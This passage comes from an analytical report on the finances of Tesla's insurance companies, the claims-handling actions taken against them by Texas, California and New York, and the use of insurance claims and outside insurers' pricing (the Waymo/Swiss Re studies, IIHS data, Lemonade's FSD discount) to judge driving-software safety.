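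These results depend on reserves, an insurer's estimates of what it still owes for past crashes. Until 2026 Tesla estimated reserves for all its states together. When it began estimating them state by state, it added $40.7 million to the California company's claims and took $37.2 million and $17.3 million off those of its other two companies, according to Coverager's *Tesla’s licensed carriers report Q1 2026 results*. California therefore did even worse in 2025 than the accounts showed at the time, and the other states did better.

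By the first half of 2026, the business as a whole was making money. The California company still reported a loss, but its costs included $67.2 million of corrections to earlier years' estimates, without which it would have made about $35 million. Without such corrections at any of the three companies, claims and handling costs were roughly 80% of premiums in California and Illinois, and a little over 60% elsewhere. The accounts don't show how much of this improvement came from higher prices and how much from fewer or cheaper crashes.

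### Why claims exceeded premiums

Teslas are expensive to repair. In 2023, Carrier Management reported that other insurers were writing off low-mileage Model Ys because repairs cost too much. Insurers that sell no cars can lose money on electric ones too. In South Korea, their loss ratio in the first half of 2026 was 105.1% on electric cars, against 85.6% on other cars, according to *Tesla boom raises concerns over Korean auto insurers' loss ratios* (Jun, 2026). Electric cars there had more accidents and costlier repairs, but their average premium was still falling.

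But expensive repairs raise the loss ratio only if the insurer doesn't charge enough for them. Tesla had less excuse than the Korean insurers for undercharging, since it makes the parts and runs some of the repair shops. Its insurance companies in Texas and Arizona cover the same models as its California company, and both had much lower loss ratios in 2025. Repair costs would explain the difference only if they were far higher in California.

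Tesla attributed the loss to a higher loss ratio than it had expected and to the costs of growth. An insurer records the commission on a new policy immediately but earns the premium gradually, so a fast-growing insurer looks less profitable than it is. This helps to explain the net loss but not the 115.6% loss ratio, because loss ratios exclude commissions.

Growth seems to have been a minor cause of the California company's claims, though it could have increased them if low prices attracted drivers whom other insurers had charged more. Up to half of the company's growth in 2025 could have come from State National's customers, whose records Tesla already had as State National's agent. Tesla General more than doubled its premiums that year while its loss ratio fell by nearly 29 points. In the first half of 2026 the California company grew by another 58% and its results improved sharply.

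California's pricing rules fit the pattern better. Insurers there need the regulator's approval to raise prices, and Tesla probably asked for what it thought it could get. In 2021, State National and Tesla requested a 4.1% increase, although by their own actuarial calculation they needed 53.4%. S&P Global (2021) reported that the state had approved no increase for private cars since April 2020, and that even 4.1% was the largest request in more than a year. The freeze lasted 32 months, and the first increases after it were well below what insurers said they needed, according to Insurance Insider US's *California auto rate approvals trickle in after lengthy moratorium*.

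The freeze doesn't explain all of Tesla's losses. It had ended well before Tesla's own insurer began underwriting in California in 2024, under a new programme with its own prices. The regulator may have resisted higher starting prices, or Tesla may not have wanted them. Tesla also lost money outside California. Tesla Property & Casualty, which sells nothing in the state, had a loss ratio of 115.3% in 2023.

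The remaining explanation is that Tesla kept premiums low to sell cars, and its executives came close to saying so. Kirkhorn told investors in January 2023 that the business was meant to make Teslas cheaper to own and that this remained the priority, though Tesla would run it "as a healthy business". On the same call, reported by Carrier Management, Musk said that Tesla's prices forced insurers such as Geico to charge Tesla owners less. Only 17% of Tesla drivers bought the company's insurance where it was available, so if Musk was right, Tesla's competitors paid for the discounts that many of the other drivers received.

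A temporary subsidy is more plausible than a permanent one, because two of the companies made profits in 2025 and the group made a profit in 2026. Kirkhorn said that most customers signed up when they took delivery of a new car and then tended to stay, which gives Tesla a reason to start with low prices and raise them later. New insurers with no cars to sell do this too. The most likely explanation is that Tesla charged too little everywhere at first, corrected this sooner outside California, and was content with low premiums because they helped car sales. The evidence that car sales influenced premiums is limited to motive and timing, and no published document shows Tesla deciding to lose money on insurance to sell cars.

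### Filings that would separate the explanations

As the 2021 filing shows, an insurer may request a smaller price change than its actuaries find justified by its claims. In California, a small request might only reflect what the regulator would accept. If Tesla also requested much less than its actuaries recommended in states that rarely refuse increases, its low prices would look deliberate.

Claim counts would help to test the other explanations. If repairs were the problem, Tesla's insurers would pay a normal number of claims per car, but each would be unusually large. Careless customers or poor driving software would instead lead to an unusually large number of claims per car. Figures for new and renewing customers would show whether growth was to blame. Car insurers already use a form published by NAIC (2025) to tell regulators how many claims they opened and how many they closed with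 and without payment.

According to Weiss Ratings, Tesla Insurance Company closed 49,337 claims for damage to cars in 2025 and paid nothing on 49% of them, about twice the national average. A claim may go unpaid because it is smaller than the deductible or because the customer withdrew it, but California's regulator has also accused the company of mishandling claims. Despite leaving so many claims unpaid, the company owed more in claims than it collected in premiums.

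Payments within the group complicate the accounts further. Tesla's collision centres repair some of the cars that Tesla insures. If the insurer pays one of them $10,000 for a repair whose parts and labour cost Tesla $7,000, the insurer records a $10,000 loss but the group has spent only $7,000. In a Texas filing from 2020, Tesla agreed to sell parts to approved body shops at a discount, which it expected to make repairs 15% cheaper (Zawacki, 2021). Part of the insurer's saving would come out of Tesla's earnings on parts, so the group would save less than the insurer. To know what crashes cost the whole group, an outsider would need to see how much the insurer paid Tesla for repairs and what those repairs cost Tesla.

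To show whether the FSD discount reflects safety, Tesla would have to publish claims per million miles with the software on and off, on similar roads. The roads need to be similar because owners choose when to use FSD and may prefer to use it on easy motorway drives.

### Whether the claims can change the car

Tesla can easily afford losses of this size. The $182.7 million averages about $46 million a quarter. CBT News' *Tesla posts record Q3 revenue, profit falls short of expectations* reports revenue of $28.1 billion for the third quarter of 2025, so the insurance loss was about 0.2% of revenue and about 3% of that quarter's $1.37 billion profit. A year later, revenue was almost the same, at $28.05 billion (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*), but profit had fallen to $787 million (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Tesla Inc. Bottom Line Declines In Q3*). The same insurance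 loss would have been about 6% of that profit.

The amount Tesla saves by fixing a safety problem depends on the claims the fix prevents, not on whether its insurers make a loss. Tesla could eliminate that loss by raising premiums, without making any car safer. Its own insurers owed roughly $1 billion in claims for 2025, so a change that cut claims by a tenth would have saved about $100 million that year, enough to pay for a good deal of engineering, even if the insurers were losing money. Tesla can therefore use low premiums to subsidise car sales and still have a financial incentive to make its cars safer.

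The pressure is weaker than it would be if Tesla insured every Tesla. In the earlier example, a maker that insured 17% of owners would bear about 40% of the harm on average. The $100 fix would save the maker only $80 per car, so the maker would skip it. Tesla's real shares are unknown, and a software fix may cost far less than $100 per car.

Most of the evidence that claims have changed Tesla's cars comes from its executives, and most of it concerns repairs. CleanTechnica's *One Key Benefit Of Tesla Insurance* (2020) quotes Musk as saying on a 2020 earnings call that a minor collision could cost about $15,000 to repair, and that knowing this let Tesla adjust the car's design and how it was repaired. In 2022 Kirkhorn said that Tesla passed information about costly claims to its engineering and software teams. In 2023 Musk gave the bumper as an example and said that Tesla had also improved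 the supply of spare parts, because an owner who waits a month for a part needs a rental car for a month.

These accounts are consistent, and Tesla had good reason to make such changes, but none includes a date, a part number or the average repair bill before and after the change. The most precise figure, the 15% saving in the Texas filing, was a forecast that depended on cheaper parts rather than a new design. Outside insurers could check the account of the bumper change because they pay for repairs to Teslas of every model year.

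Tesla also tries to make repairs cheaper when other insurers pay for them. In 2024 it hired Allen Laben, a former Geico executive, to work with outside insurers and collision shops on reducing the cost of owning a Tesla, according to Teslarati. Cheaper repairs help sell cars no matter who insures them, so Tesla might have redesigned the bumper even without its own insurance company, though perhaps later and with worse information.

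There is less evidence that insuring its cars has helped Tesla prevent crashes. Musk said in 2022 that when a car crashed, Tesla considered how to change the car's design or software to make that kind of accident less likely. Tesla also tells customers that it uses claims data to make its vehicles safer. Neither statement gives an example of a fault in the driving software that Tesla found through an insurance claim and then fixed.

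## What insurance regulators found when they examined a manufacturer's insurer

State insurance regulators can read an insurer's claim files, so in principle they could check what Tesla's executives say about those files. Between October 2025 and August 2026, California and Texas took action against Tesla's insurance business over how it handled claims, and New York refused to let it sell policies that cover only Teslas.

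### How a state examines an insurer

A financial examination checks whether an insurer will be able to pay its claims. The California Department of Insurance's *Report of Examination of the Tesla Property & Casualty, Inc* (2024) covers the five years to the end of 2022. The examiners reviewed the company's accounts, reserves, board and contracts with the rest of Tesla. A sister company, Tesla Insurance Services, sold the policies and handled the claims for 5.25% of premiums plus the actual cost of the claims work. Regulators approve such contracts in advance because a parent could otherwise take money out of its insurer by overcharging it. The examiners found that the Tesla companies had settled their bills with each other late and had filed a joint tax return without the required written agreement. They accepted the insurer's estimate of what it owed in claims.

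A market conduct examination checks whether an insurer treats its customers lawfully. Examiners sample policies and claims and compare each file with the rules. They check whether the insurer paid on time, used a licensed claims handler, and gave the customer the right notices.

Complaints help regulators decide which insurers to examine. According to the California Department of Insurance's *2025 Annual Report of the Insurance Commissioner* (2026), the state divides each insurer's share of complaints by its share of the market. An insurer with 2% of the market and 6% of the complaints would score 3.

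### Late payments in Texas

The Texas Department of Insurance examined Tesla Property & Casualty's first 16 months of business in the state, through June 2024. Texas gives insurers five business days to pay a claim they have accepted. The insurer missed this deadline on 26 of the 110 payments sampled, and the longest delay was 96 days. Unlicensed adjusters worked on five of the 110. In 11 cases, the insurer did not tell a customer in writing that it had settled, or offered to settle, a claim against them. It also had no written contract with Tesla's Texas agency, which brought in its business.

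The department received more than 100 complaints about the company in 2025, and it reviewed 39,481 claims from July 2024 to November 2025. Tesla had paid about 10% of them (roughly 3,900) late, and it had not paid the interest it owed on about 75% of those late payments. The share of claims paid late was 24% in the sample and 10% in the larger review, but this difference probably overstates the improvement, because the sample contained only claims that Tesla had paid, while the larger review presumably included some that it never paid.

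In a consent order dated 29 July 2026, Tesla agreed to a penalty of $100,000, about $25 for each late claim. Tesla had also paid customers $117,385 in overdue interest, or roughly $40 per claim.

The order lists several points in Tesla's favour. The sample came from Tesla's first months in Texas, and the company cooperated throughout, reviewed its old claims and paid the interest before the examination report came out. It introduced new procedures in November 2025, and its own figures show complaints falling from about that time. But being new to Texas can excuse only the sample's results, because the larger review began in Tesla's 17th month there and ended in its 33rd. Until the investigation, the company had no procedures for meeting the state's payment deadlines.

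### California's accusations

California's case is larger, but the companies can contest its accusations, whereas Tesla agreed not to contest the findings in Texas. On 3 October 2025 the California Department of Insurance accused Tesla Insurance Services, Tesla Insurance Company and State National of delaying payments, unreasonably denying valid claims, failing to investigate claims thoroughly and fairly, and not telling customers that the state could review a denial.

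The department first noticed a rise in complaints in August 2022. Carrier Management reports that Tesla Insurance Services and State National conceded that they had misjudged how many staff they needed, and that this caused the problems of late 2022 and early 2023. Tesla Insurance Services had no head of claims at the time, and then had three between April 2023 and May 2025. The companies promised to hire more people, but complaints kept rising. Tesla Insurance Services drew 83 complaints in 2022 and 1,481 in 2025 up to late September. The department judged 565 of the 2025 complaints justified.

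Over the whole period, the department counted more than 2,900 violations by Tesla Insurance Services, more than 2,500 by State National and 561 by Tesla Insurance Company. These totals probably overlap, because Tesla Insurance Services handled claims for both insurers. At each company, between 60% and 70% of the violations were failures to answer a claimant within 15 days.

State National's role in the case shows that a fronting insurer may provide little protection. It had no carmaker to protect, but it had delegated claims handling to Tesla's agency, so the same people handled claims from its customers and from Tesla's own.

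The department can suspend or revoke the companies' licences and fine them up to $5,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the violation was wilful. The comparison site Insurify estimated that the fines could total $12.8 million to $25.6 million. A penalty of that size would be unusual for the department, whose three general enforcement bureaus together obtained about $1.6 million in penalties, costs and restitution from everyone they pursued in 2025, according to its annual report.

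The companies had 15 days to respond. Neither Tesla nor State National answered questions from California Insider. Fourteen months later, the case appears unresolved, with no public settlement or ruling. The department's annual report, published in July 2026, mentions pending enforcement against two of the ten insurers with the most complaints but doesn't name them. Tesla has kept selling policies in California, where its insurer grew quickly in the first half of 2026.

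### New York's objection to Tesla-only insurance

New York's Department of Financial Services objected to the link between the insurance and the car. Tesla General Insurance applied on 17 July 2026 to start selling policies at the end of the year, and planned to use vehicle identification numbers to limit coverage to Teslas. The department rejected the application on 3 August. According to the trade publication Beinsure, which relies on S&P's account of the filing, the department raised concerns under section 2324 of New York's insurance law, which generally stops insurers from offering customers benefits outside the policy. The department has also applied that section to insurance tied to another product.

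A policy that only Tesla owners can buy might well induce people to buy a Tesla, particularly if it is cheap. But the department objected before reviewing the calculations behind Tesla's prices, so its refusal is not evidence that the prices were too low. It also did not object to telematics, which other insurers in New York already use.

Tesla could try again by accepting other makes of car and collecting their driving data through a phone app. The lead plaintiff in a proposed class action over delayed claims had already insured a Ram van in California through Tesla's agency, according to Carrier Management. A Tesla-owned insurer that covered many makes could use its own claims to compare Teslas with other cars, which a Tesla-only insurer can't do. It would also have reason to recover money from every carmaker except Tesla.

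### Was Tesla worse than other insurers?

Tesla's complaint count in California looks high for the size of its insurance business. The state's annual report records 16,370 complaints about private car insurance in 2025, so the 1,481 against Tesla Insurance Services by late September would be about 9% of the total. Tesla's own insurers took in $725 million in California that year, Carrier Management reported. State National's Tesla policies would bring this to at most $1.05 billion. That would be 9% of the market only if Californians spent about $12 billion a year on car insurance, and they spend several times as much. The department may count complaints differently in the two documents, but Tesla's score on its index is very probably well above 1.

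Rapid growth explains some of this. New customers are still learning how to make a claim, and an insurer must hire adjusters before the claims arrive. But complaints about Tesla Insurance Services rose from 829 in 2024 to 1,481 in less than nine months of 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 2,040, nearly two and a half times the 2024 total, while premiums across Tesla's insurance business grew by 41%. News of the class action in July 2025 may have prompted some customers to complain.

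Other growing insurers are an imperfect comparison because few grew as fast as Tesla. Premiums at Progressive and Root, two of the faster-growing ones, rose by a low-to-mid-teens percentage in 2025. If their complaints rose no faster than their premiums, Tesla did worse than growth alone would predict, but confirming this would require their complaint scores.

Insurers that sell no cars have faced similar cases. The California Department of Insurance's *Regulator takes legal action against Access Insurance to protect consumers* (2017) announced charges of improper claims handling against Access and some of its affiliates. The department later accused State Farm of 432 violations, 398 found by its examiners and 34 from complaints (California Department of Insurance, 2026). That is far fewer than it counted against Tesla's agency, but examiners find most violations by sampling files, so the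 totals depend on how many files they open. Fast-growing start-ups can also face action over pricing rather than claims, as in the department's *Notice of Noncompliance* to the insurer Spinnaker and its partner Hippo.

An insurer can therefore treat claimants badly even if no carmaker owns it. Slow claims handling was also the most common reason for insurance complaints in California in 2025, accounting for 23% of complaints across all types of insurance.

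### Whether the files show a conflict of interest

If owning the insurer led Tesla to protect its cars from blame, the claim files might include cases in which the insurer blamed the driver for something the software did, or did not pursue Tesla for money that an outside insurer would have sought. Neither the Texas order nor the published accounts of California's accusations describe any such cases.

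Understaffing explains most of what the regulators found. It would lead to unanswered messages and late payments whatever had caused a crash, and also on claims that involved no crash, such as the one for the stolen Ram van in the class action.

California's accusation that the companies did not investigate claims properly is more relevant. An adjuster who closes a file without finding out why a car left its lane can't tell the engineers about a fault. Closing files this way would hide a defect as effectively as a deliberate policy, much as General Motors' settlement committees did. But the department was referring to claims in general and hasn't suggested that Tesla avoided investigating its software.

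The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because the examiners were not looking for this kind of conflict of interest. Customers might not notice one either. Once their car has been repaired, drivers have little reason to dispute the insurer's view of what caused the crash, unless that view raises their premium or someone they injured sues them.

Missing recoveries would be even harder to notice. US insurers report the total they recover each year from salvage and other parties, but not who paid. If Tesla's insurers recovered millions from other drivers' insurers and nothing from Tesla, the published figure would look normal.

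The files do count against the argument that a carmaker will pay claims promptly because it hopes to sell the claimant another car. In 2022, Musk told investors that Tesla hoped to repair cars on the same day as a collision, because "if there's an accident, there's no argument". Yet Tesla's customers often had to wait, sometimes for months, even though Tesla both handled the claims and did the repairs. Any commercial reason it had to look after them was not enough to make it hire the staff it needed in time.

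Paying claims late does little directly to weaken Tesla's incentive to make its cars safer, because Tesla still pays them. Wrongly refusing claims would weaken that incentive more. The Texas examiners found only one payment out of 110 in which Tesla had not tried in good faith to settle promptly and fairly, and the problem there was a 21-day delay. But their sample couldn't reveal wrongful refusals, because it contained only payments. California alleges unreasonable denials, and proof of many would be stronger evidence that Tesla's claims costs understate the harm from crashes.

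### Defects are someone else's job

Insurance examiners enforce insurance law, while NHTSA is responsible for defects in cars and receives separate reports of certain crashes from carmakers. Suppose a Tesla brakes for no reason while its software is driving, and the car behind hits it. If a licensed adjuster accepts the claim, sends the right notices and pays within four days, an examiner would find no violation in the file, even if it contained the driver's account of the false braking. If the adjuster paid on the ninth business day instead, the examiner would record only the late payment as a violation.

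The samples are also too small to find rare faults reliably. If the software had caused 1% of the crashes that led to Tesla's claims, a random sample of 110 payments would have about a one-in-three chance of including no payment for such a crash. The review of 39,481 claims would have included nearly 400 claims from these crashes, but it was a check of payment dates and interest, which can be done without reading about the crash.

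California's insurance department analyses complaints by insurer, type of insurance, type of violation and postcode. This is a sensible way to find an insurer that handles claims badly, but it wouldn't show that one vehicle model brakes without cause or that crashes increased after a software update. The staff who investigate complaints also have little time to look for such patterns. In 2025, the department had 124 people handling complaints and closed 62,286 cases, about 500 each.

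To test for a conflict of interest, examiners would record whether the software was driving in each crash, whom the adjuster blamed and whether the insurer asked Tesla to repay the claim. They could then compare these records with those of outside insurers that cover the same models. If Tesla's insurer blamed drivers much more often in similar crashes, or never sought money from Tesla when other insurers did, examiners would have good reason to suspect a conflict. However, the logs that show what the software did might belong to Tesla and never reach the insurer's files.

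California's insurance commissioner may examine an insurer to check its financial condition and its compliance with the law. A single faulty update could bring thousands of claims at once to an insurer that covers mainly one make, so examiners have a financial reason to ask what its claims reveal about the cars. The published report on Tesla Property & Casualty does not mention this risk, although examiners can also raise matters with a company privately.

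## Claims comparisons and prices set by outside insurers

Insurance examiners have not used Tesla's insurance claims to judge its driving software, but researchers have used claims to judge the software of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The online insurer Lemonade risks its own money on Tesla's software by charging half price for miles driven with FSD. The Waymo research and Lemonade's pricing both give outsiders some check on what a maker says about its own safety, although much of the data in both cases comes from the maker.

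### What insurance claims measure

American drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage. Many don't report it even then, partly to avoid a higher premium. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

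Driverless-car companies report too much by comparison. Until 2025, federal rules made them report even incidents in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. But the companies don't have to say how far their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from most of their reports. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to volunteer its driverless mileage.

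An insurance claim is often a better measure of harm than either kind of report, because somebody lost enough to ask for money and an insurer had reason to check the story before paying. Claims include car park collisions that no police officer saw and leave out scrapes that cost nobody else anything. Insurers also know how many cars they cover, so they can calculate claim rates. IIHS's *Auto insurance* multiplies the number of claims per insured car (frequency) by the average payment (severity) to get the yearly cost of claims per car. If 5% of cars have a claim each year and the average payment is $6,000, that cost is $300. A safety system that prevents half the crashes that lead to claims but doubles the average payment saves the insurer nothing.

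Liability claims can be a misleading measure of safety because they depend on who was at fault. If a person drives into the back of a stationary robotaxi, that person's insurer normally pays, and the crash doesn't appear on the robotaxi company's liability record. A robotaxi that caused such crashes by braking for no reason could therefore look safer in the claims than it was. No-fault laws also keep some injury claims off the liability record, so a fair comparison needs human drivers from the same states.

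Other biases probably make robotaxis look worse. Two drivers may settle a dented door in cash, but nobody can do that with an empty car, and an injured person may be more likely to claim against a rich company. Robotaxis also work in busy city centres, while the people who live there drive some of their miles on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

Injury claims can arrive late. An injured person in California or Arizona generally has two years to sue, so a study of last year's driving will miss some claims that a study of driving from earlier years would include.

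### Waymo and Swiss Re

Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has published two studies with Waymo that compare liability claims per million miles for Waymo and for human drivers. The 2023 study covered 3.8 million miles driven in San Francisco and Phoenix without anyone behind the wheel. Waymo (2023) announced that there were no injury claims from these miles. At the human rate of 1.11 injury claims per million miles, there would have been about four, and the chance of seeing none at that rate was roughly one in 70.

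The property damage result was less precise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives the rates as 0.78 claims per million miles for Waymo and 3.26 for human drivers, a reduction of 76%. Waymo's rate is based on only three claims, so the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 30% to 95%.

The 2024 study extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. The intervals in this table are based only on the claim counts and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

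| Type of claim | Claims against Waymo | Claims expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

Average human drivers are an easy benchmark because many have old cars. The 2024 study therefore also compared Waymo with people driving models from 2018 to 2021, which often have automatic emergency braking and similar features. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to Waymo (2024).

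The human benchmark came from Swiss Re's records of privately owned cars in the postcodes where Waymo operated. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* objects that Swiss Re had to estimate how far these cars were driven, and may have got it wrong. The objection is fair, but such an error can't explain much of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. If the cars had been driven 25% further than Swiss Re estimated, the expected number of property damage claims would fall from 78 to 62, and Waymo's nine would still be 86% lower. Even if late claims raised Waymo's injury total from two to six, it would be 77% below the 26 expected from human drivers.

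The harder problem is that outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because neither Waymo nor Swiss Re has published the underlying files. Waymo supplied its own claims, Swiss Re supplied the claims for human drivers, and employees of both companies wrote the studies. Swiss Re had less reason than Waymo to want a result favorable to Waymo, since a reinsurer that underestimates a risk may later lose money on it. But Swiss Re also had reason to stay on good terms with a possible customer.

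### An independent check on Waymo

The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a partial check, because its researchers work for neither company and used crash reports instead of claims. The human figures come from state databases of police-reported crashes, so the researchers had to pick out the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would also have reported.

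They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that didn't belong, they had 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a person would probably have reported about 22% of these to the police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Of the crashes they counted, 64 occurred over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

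Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% that reflects only the number of crashes. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count matters more than this statistical uncertainty. If they should have counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would be 37%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

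The 68% is smaller than Swiss Re's 88%, but the two results are compatible because IIHS counted every crash that involved a Waymo, including those that another driver caused, and even a perfect robotaxi can't prevent all of those. Because IIHS included these crashes, its result also makes it unlikely that Waymo's good claims record comes mainly from provoking crashes that other people's insurers pay for. Kusano and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 over 7.1 million Waymo miles, with 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes.

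The benefit varied widely by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven least, its crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers' rate. An insurer that covers Waymo in a new city therefore can't assume the average will apply. Allianz Partners faces this problem in London and Munich, where it will provide Waymo's fleet and product liability insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026).

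IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage. The same records include 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, but Waymo is the only company that publishes its mileage, so nobody outside Cruise and Zoox can tell whether those numbers are high. Waymo's good record is not evidence that the other companies have good records.

Many insurers want more evidence before they change their prices. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, size and causes of losses and on repair costs. Under one traditional rule for credibility, actuaries give a group's own record full weight only once it contains 1,082 claims, and a weight of √(n/1,082) when it contains n. Waymo's record of nine property damage claims would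 get a weight of 9%, so an insurer following the rule would turn an 88% reduction in claims into a discount of about 8%.

This rule penalises safe drivers for having few claims. If the insurer instead used the 78 claims it had expected, the weight would be 27% and the discount about 24%. The gap between these figures and 88% helps explain why a careful insurer might ignore a result that researchers find convincing. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses the same problem for companies that expand into new areas. It has to use Waymo's publicly announced mileage milestones because those are what an outside actuary can get.

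### Lemonade's half-price miles

FSD (Supervised) is harder to assess than Waymo's system because the owner and the software share the driving. On 26 January 2026 Lemonade began selling a policy in Arizona that costs about 50% less per mile when FSD is engaged. It added Oregon a month later, then Colorado, Indiana and, in September, Missouri. Lemonade (2026) listed six states by November. The sixth is probably Tennessee, since Kavout names it among the states where Lemonade extended the discount to older Teslas.

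NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026) explains that customers on Lemonade's pay-per-mile policies pay a fixed base rate plus a few cents for each mile, so halving the mileage rate cuts the bill by less than half. With a hypothetical base rate of $60 a month and a mileage rate of 6 cents, someone who drives 1,000 miles by hand in a month pays $120. If FSD drives 600 of those miles at 3 cents each, the bill falls to $102, a saving of 15%.

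Lemonade's FSD insurance depends on data from Tesla. *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Lemonade connects to the customer's car through Tesla's Fleet API, a data link for outside companies, and sees which miles FSD drove. Lemonade also says that its models account for the software version and the precision of the car's sensors. The half-price offer at first required recent hardware, but older cars running a lighter version of FSD now get 30% off.

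Lemonade must have had little claims experience of its own when it chose the 50% discount. It announced its connection to Tesla cars on 11 December 2025, less than seven weeks before it sold the first policies. Phillips quotes its managers telling investors that the figure came from data they had analysed, and that public numbers showed savings at least as large. Recamara traces the discount to Lemonade's reading of Tesla's own safety data. If so, the launch price mostly reflected Lemonade's assessment of Tesla's evidence and added little new evidence.

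Tesla's *Article 39* acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving complexity, although a smaller study of fixed routes in six European cities partly addresses this. For example, motorways might have half as many crashes per mile as town roads, whoever is driving. If an owner used FSD only on motorways and drove by hand in town, FSD would appear to halve the crash rate without preventing any crashes. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman also objects that Tesla compares its new cars with an average fleet that is much older.

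Outsiders have struggled to check Tesla's safety figures for Full Self-Driving (FSD). In June 2026, two US senators asked the federal safety regulator to examine them, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that European regulators have withheld their FSD data under pressure from the company.

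An insurer can price FSD miles correctly without knowing whether they lead to fewer claims because of the software or because motorway driving is easier. If they lead to half as many claims, half price is right in either case. A profitable discount would therefore show only that the miles on which people choose to use FSD are cheap to insure, not that the software prevents crashes. The discount might then become less profitable if it encouraged owners to use FSD in town as well, where each mile would cost Lemonade more.

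### What Lemonade stands to lose

Suppose Lemonade expects 4.5 cents of claims for each mile a person drives, and charges 6 cents. It would collect $300,000 for 10 million FSD miles at 3 cents each. If FSD miles have half the risk of human-driven miles, claims would come to $225,000, the same 75% loss ratio as for human-driven miles. If they are equally risky, claims would come to $450,000, or $150,000 more than the premiums.

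Reinsurers would bear some of that loss. In July 2026 Lemonade reduced the share of its business that it passes to them from about 20% to about 18%. If this arrangement covers the FSD policies on the same terms as Lemonade's other policies, reinsurers would lose $27,000 in the example and Lemonade would lose $123,000. Tesla does not appear to share the risk, since Lemonade's launch statement describes a technical collaboration and mentions no contribution from Tesla towards claims.

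Lemonade could try to recover money from Tesla after a crash that Tesla's software caused. But EMARKETER's *Lemonade’s Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance* points out that Lemonade can price FSD miles only because Tesla makes the data available. An insurer that depends on Tesla for data might hesitate to sue it. If it did, it would lose some of the independence that makes an outside insurer useful, even though Tesla owns none of the insurer.

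Lemonade's published updates give no loss figures for the FSD policies. Their last loss ratio for all car insurance is 76%, for the third quarter of 2025, before the FSD policies launched. Later figures cover the whole company, which also insures homes and pets. *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the company's overall loss ratio was rising in the third quarter of 2026. *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that its net loss had grown from $37.5 million a year earlier. Neither change is strong evidence of how the FSD policies performed, because all of Lemonade's car insurance made up only about a sixth of its premiums in mid-2026.

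Lemonade may already know roughly whether the discount is right. Human drivers in the first Swiss Re study had 3.26 property damage claims per million miles. At that rate, about 7 million FSD miles would usually be enough to tell a halving of claims from no change. A thousand customers would cover that distance in a year if each drove 7,000 miles with FSD. Injury claims are rarer and would need about three times as many miles. Lemonade could publish this comparison without revealing anything about individual customers, and it would be better evidence than the price.

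### Independent loss data on driver assistance

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which belongs to the same organisation as IIHS, pools claims from many insurers. In 2018 it studied Tesla Model S cars from the 2014 to 2016 model years. Together, the car's crash-avoidance features reduced other people's claims for damage and injury, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Reports Tesla Model S with Advanced Features Have Fewer Physical Damage* (2018). Adding Autopilot reduced only collision claims, which cover damage to the insured car. Electrek (2018) noted that medical claims for people inside the Teslas had gone up.

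HLDI couldn't take its analysis much further. Its senior vice president, Matt Moore, said it needed to know how many Teslas had Autopilot and how often their drivers used it. Pooled claims records show the model of car but not whether a person or the software was driving. Lemonade now receives much of the information that Moore said HLDI needed.

By 2024 the evidence on partial automation had become less favourable. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reported that IIHS's president, David Harkey, said insurers' data showed no reduction in claims for vehicles with these systems compared with those without them. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, halved rear-end collisions and cut crashes with pedestrians by 30%. A plausible reason is that emergency braking acts when the driver has failed, while partial automation takes over the easy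 driving and leaves a bored driver to catch its mistakes.

Harkey's finding is the best independent reason to doubt a 50% discount, but it is becoming dated because Tesla has changed FSD a great deal since early 2024. Claims data that pool several makers' systems could also hide one that works much better than the rest. The Waymo results don't settle whether the discount is justified either, because a Waymo has no human supervisor who might stop paying attention.

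### Who pays for a wrong estimate

Tesla's own discount, Lemonade's discount and the Swiss Re studies all provide numerical estimates of how safe the software is, but different people bear the consequences if those estimates are wrong.

| Design | Who loses money if the software is riskier than estimated | Who could check the estimate |
|---|---|---|
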